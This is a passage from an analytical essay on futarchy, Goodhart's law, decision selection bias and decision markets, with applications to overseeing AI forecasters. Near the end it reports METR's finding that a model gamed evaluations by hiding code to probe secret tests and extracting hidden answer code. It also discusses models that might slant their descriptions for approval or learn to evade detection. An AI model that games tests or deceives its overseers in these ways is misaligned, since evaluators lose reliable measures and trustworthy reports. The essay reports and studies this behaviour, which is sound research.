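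Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for changes in how each person rated the repeated idea. This result gives Hanson some support, and suggests that an overseer should commit to her relative weights sooner than to her opinion of a particular plan. But three weeks of rating research ideas is weak evidence about whether a nation's values are stable over decades.

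Hanson's step-by-step method of building the measure also helps, because legislators compare definitions by the choices they imply. His paper includes a more systematic version, suggested by Peter McCluskey, in which legislators would choose a range of hypothetical comparisons between national outcomes and private groups would propose welfare measures. The official measure would be the one traders expected to make the fewest errors on the comparisons. Juries or the legislature would later decide a random sample of those comparisons. People could then judge cases without writing a formula, though an actual bill might still have a consequence that the comparisons left out.

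### Gathering forecasts before preferences

Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, reverse futarchy's order. They consider a group that must choose one of several projects. Its members care which project wins, and they also have information about how each would affect outsiders. For example, the shareholders of a non-profit company might vote on a proposal that affects the climate. For project k, V is the total value to the members and B is the effect on everyone else. The aim is to choose the project with the highest V plus expected B. The mechanism works as follows:

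1. Members forecast B for every project, through a prediction market or a system of wagers.
2. Members buy votes for or against each project. The cost rises with the square of the number of votes, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. The mechanism adds artificial voters who vote as if the forecast effects on outsiders were their own gains and losses.
3. The mechanism draws the winner at random, with a much higher chance for projects that have more votes. If A is a project's vote total, its chance is proportional to e raised to the power A.
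4. After the project's effects become known, the mechanism pays the forecasters for accuracy.

Members have two reasons to cheat. Someone who wants a new factory may forecast too little pollution so that the artificial voters support it. Someone who has made a profitable forecast about the factory may vote for it to collect, even if she prefers another project.

Monroe and Waggoner remove the incentive to vote for a project to profit from a forecast about it by dividing each payment by the project's chance of winning. A forecast about a project with a 20 percent chance pays five times as much if that project wins, so its expected payment doesn't depend on how anyone votes. Forecasters still have an incentive to lie about pollution, but large lies are expensive. In the market version, shifting the final forecast by an amount d costs the forecaster d²/β on average, where the designer sets β.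 If nobody can gain more than 4 units from the decision and β is 1, nobody will shift a forecast by more than 2, because a larger shift would cost more than 4.

With two projects, expected welfare in equilibrium is provably close to the best possible when no individual has too much at stake. Let T be the total welfare from the better project divided by the largest value any member places on a project. With the numbers above, the mechanism achieves at least 89 percent of the best possible welfare when T is 1,000, and at least 98 percent when T is 100,000. For three or more projects, the guarantee depends on results about the voting stage that are still incomplete.

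The proof shows that people can act as both voters and forecasters without ruining the decision. It doesn't show that values and beliefs are separable, because it assumes that members know their values before they receive information, and that the information concerns only outsiders. Monroe and Waggoner say their mechanism could also run when members' preferences depend on what they learn, but they leave open its strategic properties in that case. The mechanism also requires payments in money and assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

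### Should overseers revise their weights?

An overseer who sets the weights on her values before seeing an AI system's forecasts is like Hanson's legislature. She can't adjust the weights to favour a plan she already likes. A forecaster with goals of its own also has fewer ways to influence her decision, since it would have to misstate facts that somebody might later check.

An overseer may build a mistaken belief into the weights. Suppose she set a penalty of 3,000 points for data loss because she thought staff would need 3,000 hours to rebuild the files, but the forecaster estimates 400 hours. At one point per hour, the penalty should be 400, and the rule should pick Plan A instead of Plan B, even though her values haven't changed. She could have avoided the problem by giving a weight only to staff hours and asking the forecaster to include the hours spent rebuilding files. When a forecast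 makes an overseer want to change a weight, she should check whether she has learned a fact, because facts belong in the forecasts.

Sometimes she will have discovered a value she left out. If the forecast shows that Plan B would require staff to work through a public holiday, she may realise that her objective has no term for this. A rule with fixed weights would leave it out of the decision. I think this is the strongest reason to allow revision.

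Revision also has risks. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes experts who changed their criteria after seeing a model's output, and asks how much their standards had changed and how much they were reacting to the particular examples. An overseer who reads one system's forecasts could have the same problem. If the system describes the hours that Plan A saves in detail but covers the data loss in a single line, she may lower her penalty for data loss even though every number is accurate. If a developer rewards the system whenever the overseer approves its plan, that would train the system to slant its descriptions in this way.

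She could instead leave the evaluation until the results are in. The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposes such a system, called predictocracy, in which forecasters predict how later evaluators will judge a policy. Nobody has to write a formula in advance, but the evaluators may make systematic errors. Hanson quotes Abramowicz as saying that it isn't clear beforehand whether those errors would be worse than a legislature's errors in defining GDP+.

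A reasonable compromise is for the overseer to record her weights and reasons before she sees the forecasts, and to test any later change on other decisions. If she lowers the penalty to 500 points for these records but would not do so for similar payroll files, she is probably adjusting the weights to fit a plan she already prefers. This takes time, so an overseer with thousands of small actions to approve might revise the weights only between batches.

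## What goes wrong when the chosen measure becomes the target?

An overseer who has tested her weights and receives honest forecasts can still end up with a bad plan. Suppose someone proposes Plan D, to photograph every file in the company's records and keep only the pictures. It would save 150 hours with a 0.1 percent risk of data loss. With a penalty of 3,000 points for data loss, it scores 150 − 3 = 147, above Plan B's 54, so the rule picks it. The forecasts turn out to be right, and the company counts the hours and losses correctly. But staff can no longer search the records, because the pictures contain no searchable text. The overseer would have objected to that, but her objective didn't include a term for whether staff could search the records.

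Nobody in this example lied or falsified a figure, but it is still metric gaming.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

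Futarchy is vulnerable to this problem because its rule selects policies only by their predicted effect on the measure. Hanson concedes that a policy can raise measured welfare either by raising real welfare or by raising the error, the amount by which the measure overstates real welfare. A successful proposal earns the same reward either way. A trader who can see that the policy is worthless still has to bid up its price, since her bet pays according to measured welfare. The rule therefore rewards people for finding ways to raise the measure without raising real welfare.

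David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the options with the highest scores owe part of their score to error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
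- Extremal: the correlation holds for ordinary options and breaks down for extreme ones.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together without one causing the other. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that selects long answers may get length without quality, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains.
- Adversarial: somebody deliberately manipulates the measure.

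Only adversarial gaming needs anyone to act in bad faith.

### Choosing the best of 100 policies

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each of 100 policies has a true value G, where zero means the policy leaves the country as well off as before. The measure M equals G plus an error. G and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Traders forecast M perfectly, and the government adopts the policy with the highest M.

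1. The variances add up, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The winning policy's expected measured score is therefore 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5.
3. G and the error contribute equally to the variance of M, so on average half of any measured score is true value. The winner's expected true value is about 1.8.

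The government expects 3.5 and gets 1.8. That is still far better than choosing at random, which would give 0 on average, and not very far below the 2.5 it could have had by seeing true values directly. Comparing more policies raises the true value of the winner, but the overstatement grows just as fast:

| Policies compared | Winner's measured score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
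|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A more accurate measure overstates the true value less. If the error has half the variance of the true value, about two thirds of a very high score is real, according to a formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They call the case with normal distributions benign. Among the very highest scores, the measure becomes almost useless for telling policies apart, but the expected true value keeps rising.

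Futarchy adopts any policy that beats the status quo by a set margin, rather than picking one winner from 100. With no margin, half of the policies in this example would pass, and a quarter of those would do harm. If the government required a measured gain of at least 2 points, about 4 percent of the adopted policies would do harm, but it would adopt only 8 percent of all proposals and miss many good ones.

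### When a few errors are very large

Now suppose the measure is exactly right for 99 percent of policies and overstates the other 1 percent by 10 points because they exploit a loophole. The variance of the error is almost the same as before. Among 100 policies, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one uses the loophole. If any do, the rule will almost certainly pick one of them, and its expected true value is only about 0.3. Averaged over all cases, the winner's true value falls from 1.8 to 1.1.

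The loophole is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, one where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. With normal errors, a very high score usually comes from a fairly good policy and a fairly large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, the error behind such a score is usually enormous, so the score is almost no guide to how good the policy is.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study selection by a score whose errors are independent of the options' true values. They prove that if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then as the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of the options that meet it falls back to the average of all options, so selection achieves nothing. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without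 limit.

Selecting for the measure can be worse than choosing at random if the measure's errors depend on the true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which options with low true values have large errors, so selecting for the measure drives the true value to its minimum. Plan D is somewhat similar, because it saved the hours by leaving out the text.

The more closely a measure correlates with the goal, the more selective a rule based on it can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. At a correlation of 0.9, a rule should narrow the options to no fewer than roughly the top half, and at 0.99 to no fewer than the top 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no measure of national welfare is likely to approach.

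Heavy tails can also help, because true values may have them too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the measure works very well for finding the best options if the true values have a heavier tail than the errors. Hanson's view that policy explains much of the difference in wealth between nations suggests that a few policies have enormous benefits. Whether the loopholes in GDP are even larger is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of such tails in real applications as future work.

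### Is GDP good enough?

Hanson thinks GDP may be a good enough measure, and that legislators could improve on it. He expects that a few decades of choosing whatever policies most raised average future GDP would leave a nation much richer, and happier too. He knows the old story of the Soviet factory with a quota set by weight, which made a few enormous nails. But he argues that companies also pay chief executives, plant managers and salespeople by imperfect measures, and that the resulting problems often seem manageable. He adds that any government that learns from crude statistics may respond to the errors in them.

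Futarchy's basic rule adopts a policy based only on the predicted value of the chosen measure. In contrast, a company that pays its salespeople by revenue usually has a manager who can stop an absurd sale, and a minister who reads GDP figures also knows many other things about a policy.

GDP counts paid services and leaves out unpaid care. Suppose a law required parents to look after each other's children for a fee instead of their own for nothing. GDP would rise every year by the amount of the fees, and traders would correctly forecast the rise. If GDP were the chosen measure, that forecast would be enough for futarchy to adopt the law, even though no legislature would pass it.

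The evidence that GDP tracks welfare also comes from countries that did not choose their policies by searching for whatever raised GDP most. People in countries with a high GDP are plainly better off on average, but, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue, a correlation between a measure and a goal is weak evidence that maximising the measure is safe.

Statistics such as GDP and life expectancy are hard to fake but leave out much of what people care about. Surveys can capture more of it but are easier to manipulate. For example, a company whose profits depended on a happiness score could run advertisements that persuaded people to rate their lives an eight instead of a seven.

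### Would the safeguards work?

The child-care loophole disappears if legislators broaden the measure to include the value of unpaid work at home, an extension of GDP that Hanson says economists have already explored. He would include every factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the best available data are noisy. Economists sometimes recommend flat salaries for teachers because those paid by test scores may neglect everything the tests miss. Hanson replies that traders only estimate results and have no effort to divert, so there is no similar reason to leave noisy factors out. That seems right, and including even a poor measure of how easily staff could find a file would have stopped Plan D.

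A broad measure can also average out errors. If legislators combined four measures whose errors were independent and equally large, the top-scoring policy out of 100 would have an expected true value of 2.2 instead of 1.8. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest pooling measures like this, though they leave the method to future work. Pooling helps much less when the measures all omit the same thing. The child-care law, for example, would raise GDP, household income and the number of paid jobs together.

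Long horizons protect against policies that raise the measure only briefly. If Hanson's simplest measure discounted future years at 3 percent, 55 percent of its weight would fall more than twenty years ahead, so a policy that sold off a country's forests would get little credit for a few good years of timber sales. But a long horizon doesn't help against a lasting error, such as counting the child-care fees, which would be included every year.

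However long its time horizon, the measure would miss the loss from human extinction, because bets pay only if someone survives to settle them. A policy that raised both GDP and the risk of extinction would therefore look better than it was. Hanson suggests adding estimates of such risks to the measure if this bias is large.

Legislative revision is the most important safeguard, because no measure will be right the first time. Hanson's second market, on next year's definition of welfare, would probably stop the child-care law before it took effect, because traders would expect legislators to close such an obvious loophole. The market would work less well if legislators enjoyed taking credit for the rising figure. Hanson also accepts that it might give more power to representatives with private information about coming changes to the definition.

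A government could also select less aggressively, for example by picking at random from the ten highest-scoring policies out of 100. With the 1 percent loophole, the expected true value would rise from 1.1 to about 1.6, because most of the top ten would be genuinely good policies. With normal errors, it would fall from 1.8 to about 1.2. Random selection therefore makes sense only where loopholes are a serious danger, and it would be hard to explain to citizens why the government had chosen a law at random.

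### Metric gaming by AI systems

Developers of AI systems have the same problem when they train or select a system by its score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate it with a simulation of an algorithm that recommends content to a user, whose tastes gradually shift towards whatever it has recommended. Their measure, predicted satisfaction, accurately reflected the user's original tastes but underestimated this shift. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and found a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual satisfaction. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction scored 61,099 on that measure but only 986 on actual satisfaction, for which the highest score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say their example is too simple to prove that this happens in practice.

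Chatbot training is a more realistic test. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. They usually also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, in the hope that the reward model will remain accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not be enough when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a chatbot could give one answer in a thousand that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000, and leave the other 999 unchanged. Its average score would rise by about 10 points, although its answers would be no better overall. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty for such rare answers can be made as small as one likes.

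The same researchers tested two reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 answers from one chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for high-scoring text found nothing that a chatbot could easily exploit. This is encouraging, but the models were small, and the researchers warn that rewards from other sources could behave differently. They also think that errors probably depend on quality in practice, while their reassuring results for light tails assume that they don't.

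None of this requires an AI system that tries to cheat. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study adversarial gaming because its models were not powerful enough for it, but warned that later models might be. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, has since reported such gaming in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to score better. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

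METR's estimate depends heavily on how it treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Suppose a regulator had required special approval for models with a time horizon above 50 hours. The model would have been exempt under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but would have needed approval under either of the others. METR relied on judgement instead, using other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

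METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It did not design the tests to find out why, and it notes that the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The amount of detected cheating can also become a faulty measure. METR warns that if future models show far fewer problems, they may have learned to evade detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

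### Does a pure forecaster avoid the problem?

A system that only forecasts, and is trained to be accurate, has no incentive to game the measure. For Plan D, it would correctly forecast 150 hours saved and a 0.1 percent risk, and the decision rule would then make a bad choice based on those forecasts. Making the forecaster more accurate wouldn't help, and could do harm if its mistakes had been hiding the loophole.

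The danger also depends on how many plans the rule compares. The top score is more likely to come from a gap in the objective if another AI system drafts 10,000 plans than if staff think of five. A guardrail that only blocks harmful actions, like the one in Bengio's design, is less exposed to gaps in its definition of harm because it doesn't select the plan with the highest score. But an agent that kept revising a blocked plan until it passed would in effect be searching for those gaps.

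An AI forecaster has one advantage over a market here, because an overseer can ask it about things outside her objective, such as how long staff would take to find a file under each plan, or which results of the winning plan would surprise the people who use the records. Traders earn money only by predicting the official number, so they have no reason to mention that Plan D makes the records unsearchable. The overseer would have to ask the forecaster before the rule puts a plan into effect, and she should start with plans that have unusually high scores.

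## Do the forecasts show what a decision would cause?

Even with a perfect measure, futarchy's rule can pick the wrong policy if it compares the wrong forecasts. A legislature wants to know how well off the country would be if it adopted a bill and if it didn't. A conditional market instead estimates how well off the country will be in the futures where the bill passes and in the futures where it fails. Those futures may differ in other ways, because whatever leads a government to pass a bill may also affect welfare.

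A market price estimates E[W|N], the expected welfare given the news that the new policy has passed. Statisticians write E[W|do(N)] for the expected welfare if somebody imposed the policy. The two are equal when nothing that influences the decision also influences welfare other than through the decision. A medical trial meets this condition by assigning the drug at random.

In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets show how likely an outcome is if a decision is made, but not whether the decision would cause it. For example, traders would give better odds that a person is charming if that person reads Dynomight's blog, even though reading it doesn't make people charming.

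### Firing a chief executive

Dynomight later used the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk, with a pair of markets like the one Hanson proposed for chief executives. Traders bet on Tesla's share price in six months. The price could be lower in the firing market even if traders don't think firing him would hurt the company, because a falling share price could itself cause the board to fire him. The board can rule that out by deciding next week, well before the bets settle, but its decision may still reflect something it knows that traders don't.

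Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that orders have secretly collapsed, and that only the board knows whether they have. With invented figures:

| | Chance | Share price if he stays | Share price if fired | Chance the board fires him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders are normal | 80% | $300 | $310 | 10% |
| Orders have collapsed | 20% | $200 | $210 | 80% |

Firing him adds $10 to the share price in both cases. But the board fires him in 24 percent of all futures, and orders have collapsed in two thirds of those. The price in the firing market should therefore be (16 × 210 + 8 × 310) / 24, or about $243. The same calculation for the other market gives about $295. A board that followed these prices would keep him, because firing him would appear to lower the share price by about $50 when it actually raises it by $10.

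This distortion is called decision selection bias. Hanson has known about it since at least 2002, when he included it in a list of potential problems in a talk (*Conditional Markets*). His post *Decision Selection Bias* also uses a chief executive as its example. A point on a graph represents the company's value with and without her. Traders know only that the point lies somewhere in an oval, while the board sees exactly where it is and makes the better choice. Traders therefore price each choice by averaging over only the points where the board would make it. In Hanson's figure, the company would do better on average without her, but the prices favor keeping her.

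Hanson says he designed that figure as a worst case. He draws similar ovals with other correlations and concludes that the problem is rare overall. The drawings show that a bias often leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, but they aren't evidence of how often real boards or governments resemble the worst case.

### The two coins

Dynomight's best-known example doesn't need a board with secrets. An exchange will flip one of two coins and pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads:

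- Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin. There is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 percent chance that it always lands tails.

Each coin has its own market. The exchange flips the coin with the higher closing price and refunds everyone who traded in the other market. One day before trading ends, the exchange reveals which kind of trick coin B is.

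If somebody had to choose a coin at the start, coin A would be slightly better. But a trader who buys a contract on coin B gets her money back if the coin turns out to be useless, because the market will then choose coin A. She loses only if the market makes a mistake. Suppose it makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, whichever kind of coin B is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B always lands heads, given that the market chooses it, is:

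(0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) = 0.5605 / 0.581 ≈ 0.96

So the early price of coin B should be about 96 cents, not 59. A trader who bought at 80 cents would have a 56 percent chance of gaining 20 cents and a 2 percent chance of losing 80 cents, and would otherwise get a refund. On average she would make almost 10 cents.

The bias shrinks as the final choice becomes less closely related to the coin's true nature:

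| Chance of a wrong choice | Early price of coin B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 cents |
| 5% | 96 cents |
| 20% | 85 cents |
| 50% | 59 cents |

At 50 percent the choice is random, and the price is what it should be.

Bolton Bailey ran this thought experiment as a real market. In Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, everybody knew that coin A was more likely to land heads, yet traders bid coin B far above it. By the time the market closed, the prices did reflect what each coin would do. This was one market on an artificial question, but it shows that real traders will price in the refund when the stakes are this easy to see. The early bias did no damage because nobody had to act on the early price.

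Dynomight then changed the example so that the bias would last until the decision. Every day the exchange draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it draws 1, it chooses a coin immediately. If it draws 2, it reveals the nature of coin B, and otherwise nothing happens. The news and the decision are therefore equally likely to come first, and traders never know in advance which will.

If the decision comes before the news, the market picks whichever coin has the higher price. Suppose that is B. The market then picks B whenever the decision comes first and in 59 percent of the other cases. It picks B and gets heads in 59 percent of all cases, so the price of B should be 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents. That is above the 60 cents for coin A, as supposed, so the market picks the worse coin whenever the decision comes first.

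Choosing the worse coin lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss could be much larger. If coin B had a 45 percent chance of always landing heads, the same formula would give it a price of 62 cents. That would still be higher than coin A's price, and choosing coin B would lower the chance of heads by 15 percentage points.

### Would a different payment formula help?

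Dynomight claims to have proved that the exchange can't remove the bias by paying traders differently. The proof covers markets that cancel bets if the final price falls below some threshold and otherwise calculate payments from the price a trader paid, the final price and the outcome, whatever the formula.

Suppose a bill passes only if its price ends above 60. Two traders both think there is an even chance of that, and both expect the welfare index to reach 70 if it happens. They disagree about the other half of cases, where one thinks forcing the bill through would lead to an index of 50 and the other thinks 20. Their estimates of what the bill would cause are therefore 60 and 45, the averages over both halves. But the exchange refunds both traders whenever the price ends below 60, so their disagreement never affects what they expect to be paid. If they also agree about everything else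 that happens when the bill passes, they will be willing to pay the same price under any formula.

The proof shows that no formula can make traders reveal beliefs about cases in which the exchange always refunds them. It doesn't show that futarchy picks the wrong policy, because futarchy only needs to rank the options correctly, and it can do that with inaccurate prices. Futarchy also has a second market, which pays out when the first one doesn't. The coin that is sometimes chosen before the news arrives is better evidence that futarchy picks wrongly, because there the ranking itself is wrong. The proof also assumes a refund every time the price falls below the threshold, so it doesn't apply if the government adopts some bills priced below it, for example at random.

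### Hanson's remedies

Hanson accepts that prices in both coin examples are badly biased, and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He answers that the bias requires three things to happen in order: traders set the price, somebody then learns something new, and that information influences the decision. A government that prevents this sequence should have no selection bias.

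One way to prevent it is to let people who know what the decision makers know trade in the market. If Tesla's directors could bet on a collapse in orders, both prices would fall, to $210 if the board fires Musk and $200 if he stays. If orders were normal, the prices would be $310 and $300. Either way, the market would correctly value the firing at $10. Directors of a listed company would have legal trouble doing this, but the board could instead publish what it knows, as Hanson suggests.

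He also wants the decision to follow the prices immediately, at a time announced just beforehand, so that traders don't have to worry that it will depend on something they haven't heard yet. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he proposes measuring the prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before that period, so that any news comes out early.

When nobody knows in advance the best time to decide, Hanson would hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In the original coin example, choosing coin A on the first day gives a 60 percent chance of heads, and coin B gives 59 percent. Waiting for the news gives 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84 percent, if nobody then makes a mistake. The high early price of coin B was a distorted sign that waiting was valuable, and a market with waiting as a third option can show that value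 directly.

Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026) suggests a related solution for decisions that are still some time away. Alexander calls confounding the fatal flaw of conditional markets. In his example, markets forecast economic growth under each party, and there is a 25 percent chance that somebody strikes oil before the election. Democratic policies would add three percentage points of growth over Republican ones with or without the oil, but a discovery would raise growth under either party and make a Republican victory more likely. The ordinary conditional prices therefore put the Democratic advantage at only 1.4 points. Alexander would open another pair of markets, where people bet today on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. Everybody will know by then whether oil was found, so the new markets correctly give a difference of three points.

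This would also fix the original coin example. There is a 59 percent chance that coin B's price will be 100 cents on the last day, and otherwise it will be zero, so a bet on that price is worth 59 cents today. But Alexander acknowledges that the method fails if something still hidden on the last day affects both the election and the economy. For example, voters might each know that their own finances are improving before any statistics show it.

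Timing is therefore a good remedy for news that everybody will hear before the decision. But it conflicts with Hanson's example of a cautious rule that averages the price gap over each of two weeks. Prices from the start of those weeks can carry the bias even if everybody has the relevant information by the end. A shorter period would reduce the bias but make a brief distortion of the price more influential.

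### Can the market create the bias by itself?

Another critic, writing on the forum LessWrong, argues that putting the market in charge wouldn't remove the bias, because traders can create it themselves. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a huge bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slight harm, but traders might believe that a country builds one only when times are good.

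To put numbers on this, suppose the welfare index will be 70 in good times and 50 in bad times, with an even chance of each, and that the bull would lower it by one point. Traders think the bull has a 60 percent chance of approval if good times are coming and a 40 percent chance if they aren't. The prices should then be:

- If the bull is approved: 0.6 × 69 + 0.4 × 49 = 61
- If the bull is rejected: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58

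With a required margin of 2 cents, the bull passes. A trader who knew the bull was harmful and bet accordingly would lose money on average, because bets conditional on approval stand mostly in good times.

The same effect can lead the market to reject a bailout that would help. Suppose a bailout would raise the index by four points in bad times and do nothing in good ones, for an average gain of two points. If its chance of approval is 60 percent in bad times and 40 percent in good ones, the price is 60.4 with the bailout and 62 without it. The price is lower with the bailout because traders see its approval as a sign that a crisis is coming.

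The bias is worst when nobody is sure how the economy is doing. If the chance of good times were 95 percent instead of 50, traders would learn little from the bull's approval, and the price for approval would be 0.2 points below the price for rejection. The critic finds this especially damaging because a government has the most to gain from a market when information is scattered among many people.

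The figures for the bull, though, assume that its approval remains uncertain, when under the rule it passes whenever the gap is large enough. Once traders can see that it is about to pass, they learn nothing more about the economy from its approval, so the approval price should fall to 59, the average of 69 and 49.

The bull might still pass. Few traders would expect the rejection bets to stand, so they would have little reason to correct a strange price in that market. If they thought only a crisis could stop the bull, the rejection price could stay at 50. The critic compares this to a superstition that people keep because everyone else shares it. The superstition could even be useful to some traders. Someone with private information about a coming recession could put all her money in whichever market she expected to stand, instead of tying up half of it in bets the exchange will refund.

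But a wealthy trader could make money by breaking the superstition. If the approval price is 59 and the margin is 2 cents, she can stop the bull by pushing the rejection price from 50 to just above 57, paying about 54 cents per contract on average. Because her own trades would have caused the bull to fail, its failure would not be a sign of bad times, and she would expect an index of 60. If other traders sold enough to stop her, the bull would pass and she would get a refund.

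A LessWrong defender of futarchy makes the general version of this argument. A trader may reasonably think that a high price shows somebody else knows something, but not if she raised it herself. Buying to raise the price won't always work, because she may have to wait years for her profit, and some of those who sell to her may really know that a recession is coming. The superstition is therefore a plausible problem for markets with little money in them, but the critic doesn't show that it would be the usual result. The critic's only field evidence, from conditional markets at Ford, is circumstantial.

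If the bull made people more confident and their confidence improved the economy, the improvement would be a real effect of building it, and traders would be right to count it.

### Letting chance decide some cases

The outcome of a lottery doesn't depend on the economy, so a decision made by lottery can't reveal anything about it. Hanson has long recognised random decisions as a remedy. Making them often enough is difficult for a government, since randomly adopting bad policies would be harmful. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests that it instead randomly reject about 5 percent of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. He thinks this would give good estimates of welfare without the policy, though the estimates with the policy could still be biased.

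A commenter on Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to depend specifically on the random decisions, and they usually would. If a proposal has an even chance of winning in the market, the market rejects it 50 percent of the time and the lottery rejects it another 2.5 percent. More than 95 percent of the rejections would still reflect whatever information moved the market. Hanson's version works much better when traders are nearly certain that a proposal will win. If it has a 99 percent chance, the lottery accounts for about five sixths of the rejections.

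A similar objection, made with the bronze bull example, is that settling a small share of cases by coin flip would do little to reduce the bias. If a coin decided 5 percent of all proposals and the exchange treated those cases like any others, the price gap in favour of the bull would fall only from 3 points to 2.8, and the bull would still pass. This objection is correct. A government would have to make most of its decisions at random to get rid of the bias this way.

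A better method is to settle bets only when the decision is made at random. Hanson describes a version in which decision makers roll two dice and, if both show one, flip a coin to decide the policy. The relevant prices are those conditional on that roll, which happens once in 36 times. In the coin example, coin B would trade at 59 cents, because the exchange would refund traders whenever anybody chose the coin for a reason. Officials could use these prices to make the other 35 out of 36 decisions.

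The exchange cancels all bets in cases where officials follow the market, so a trader with no other interest in the decision earns nothing from those cases. She should therefore forecast what the policy would do if chance chose it. The critic replies that the bias would return because traders would still take account of how officials use the prices, but this seems mistaken.

Someone with an interest in the decision, however, may bet to influence it. The critic imagines two contractors bidding for government work. The worse one has more money and uses it to keep its own market price higher. The exchange settles bets only in the 1 percent of cases where a coin flip chooses the contractor. In the other 99 percent, officials pick the contractor with the higher market price 80 percent of the time.

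The worse contractor therefore has a 0.99 × 0.8, or 79.2 percent, chance of winning the contract through the officials. It risks losing its stake only if the lottery happens and the contractor wins the coin toss, a 0.5 percent chance. Even if it lost the whole stake then, it would break even with a stake of 0.792 / 0.005, or about 158 times the value of the contract. A rival trader who knew the price was wrong would have to tie up a similar amount of money for the same small chance of being paid.

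The figure is somewhat too high, because the contractor would sometimes win without manipulating the market. If officials ignore the price 20 percent of the time, manipulation raises the contractor's chance of winning through the officials' decision by 59.4 percentage points, and the break-even stake is about 119 times the contract. That is still far too much for honest traders to match if they have to put up all the money themselves.

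However, the exchange can make the rare payments larger. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes this for forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up in a repeat study, where researchers can repeat only a few. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being selected, the market multiplies traders' payoffs by 20 for the studies that are. Traders then have the same incentive to forecast each study as they would if researchers were going to repeat them all. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the same property in decision markets where the decision is partly random. A forecaster in these markets expects to earn as much as in a set of independent prediction markets.

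In the contractor's case, the exchange would multiply gains and losses by 200. The contractor's expected loss would rise by the same factor, so its break-even stake would fall from 158 times the contract's value to about 0.8 times. Anyone who bet against the contractor would also have a normal expected profit.

The remaining difficulty is ensuring that traders can pay losses 200 times as large. Other defenders of futarchy point out that each trader needs the money only in the rare cases when the bets stand. An exchange could run 1,000 markets, announce that it will settle one of them at random, and let traders use the same deposit in all of them. Alternatively, traders could buy lottery tickets that pay a dollar only if their market settles. If the chance of settlement is 0.5 percent, a ticket should cost about half a cent. If these arrangements worked, they would mostly remove the critic's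 objection about tied-up money, though a rich contractor could still spend more than its opponents.

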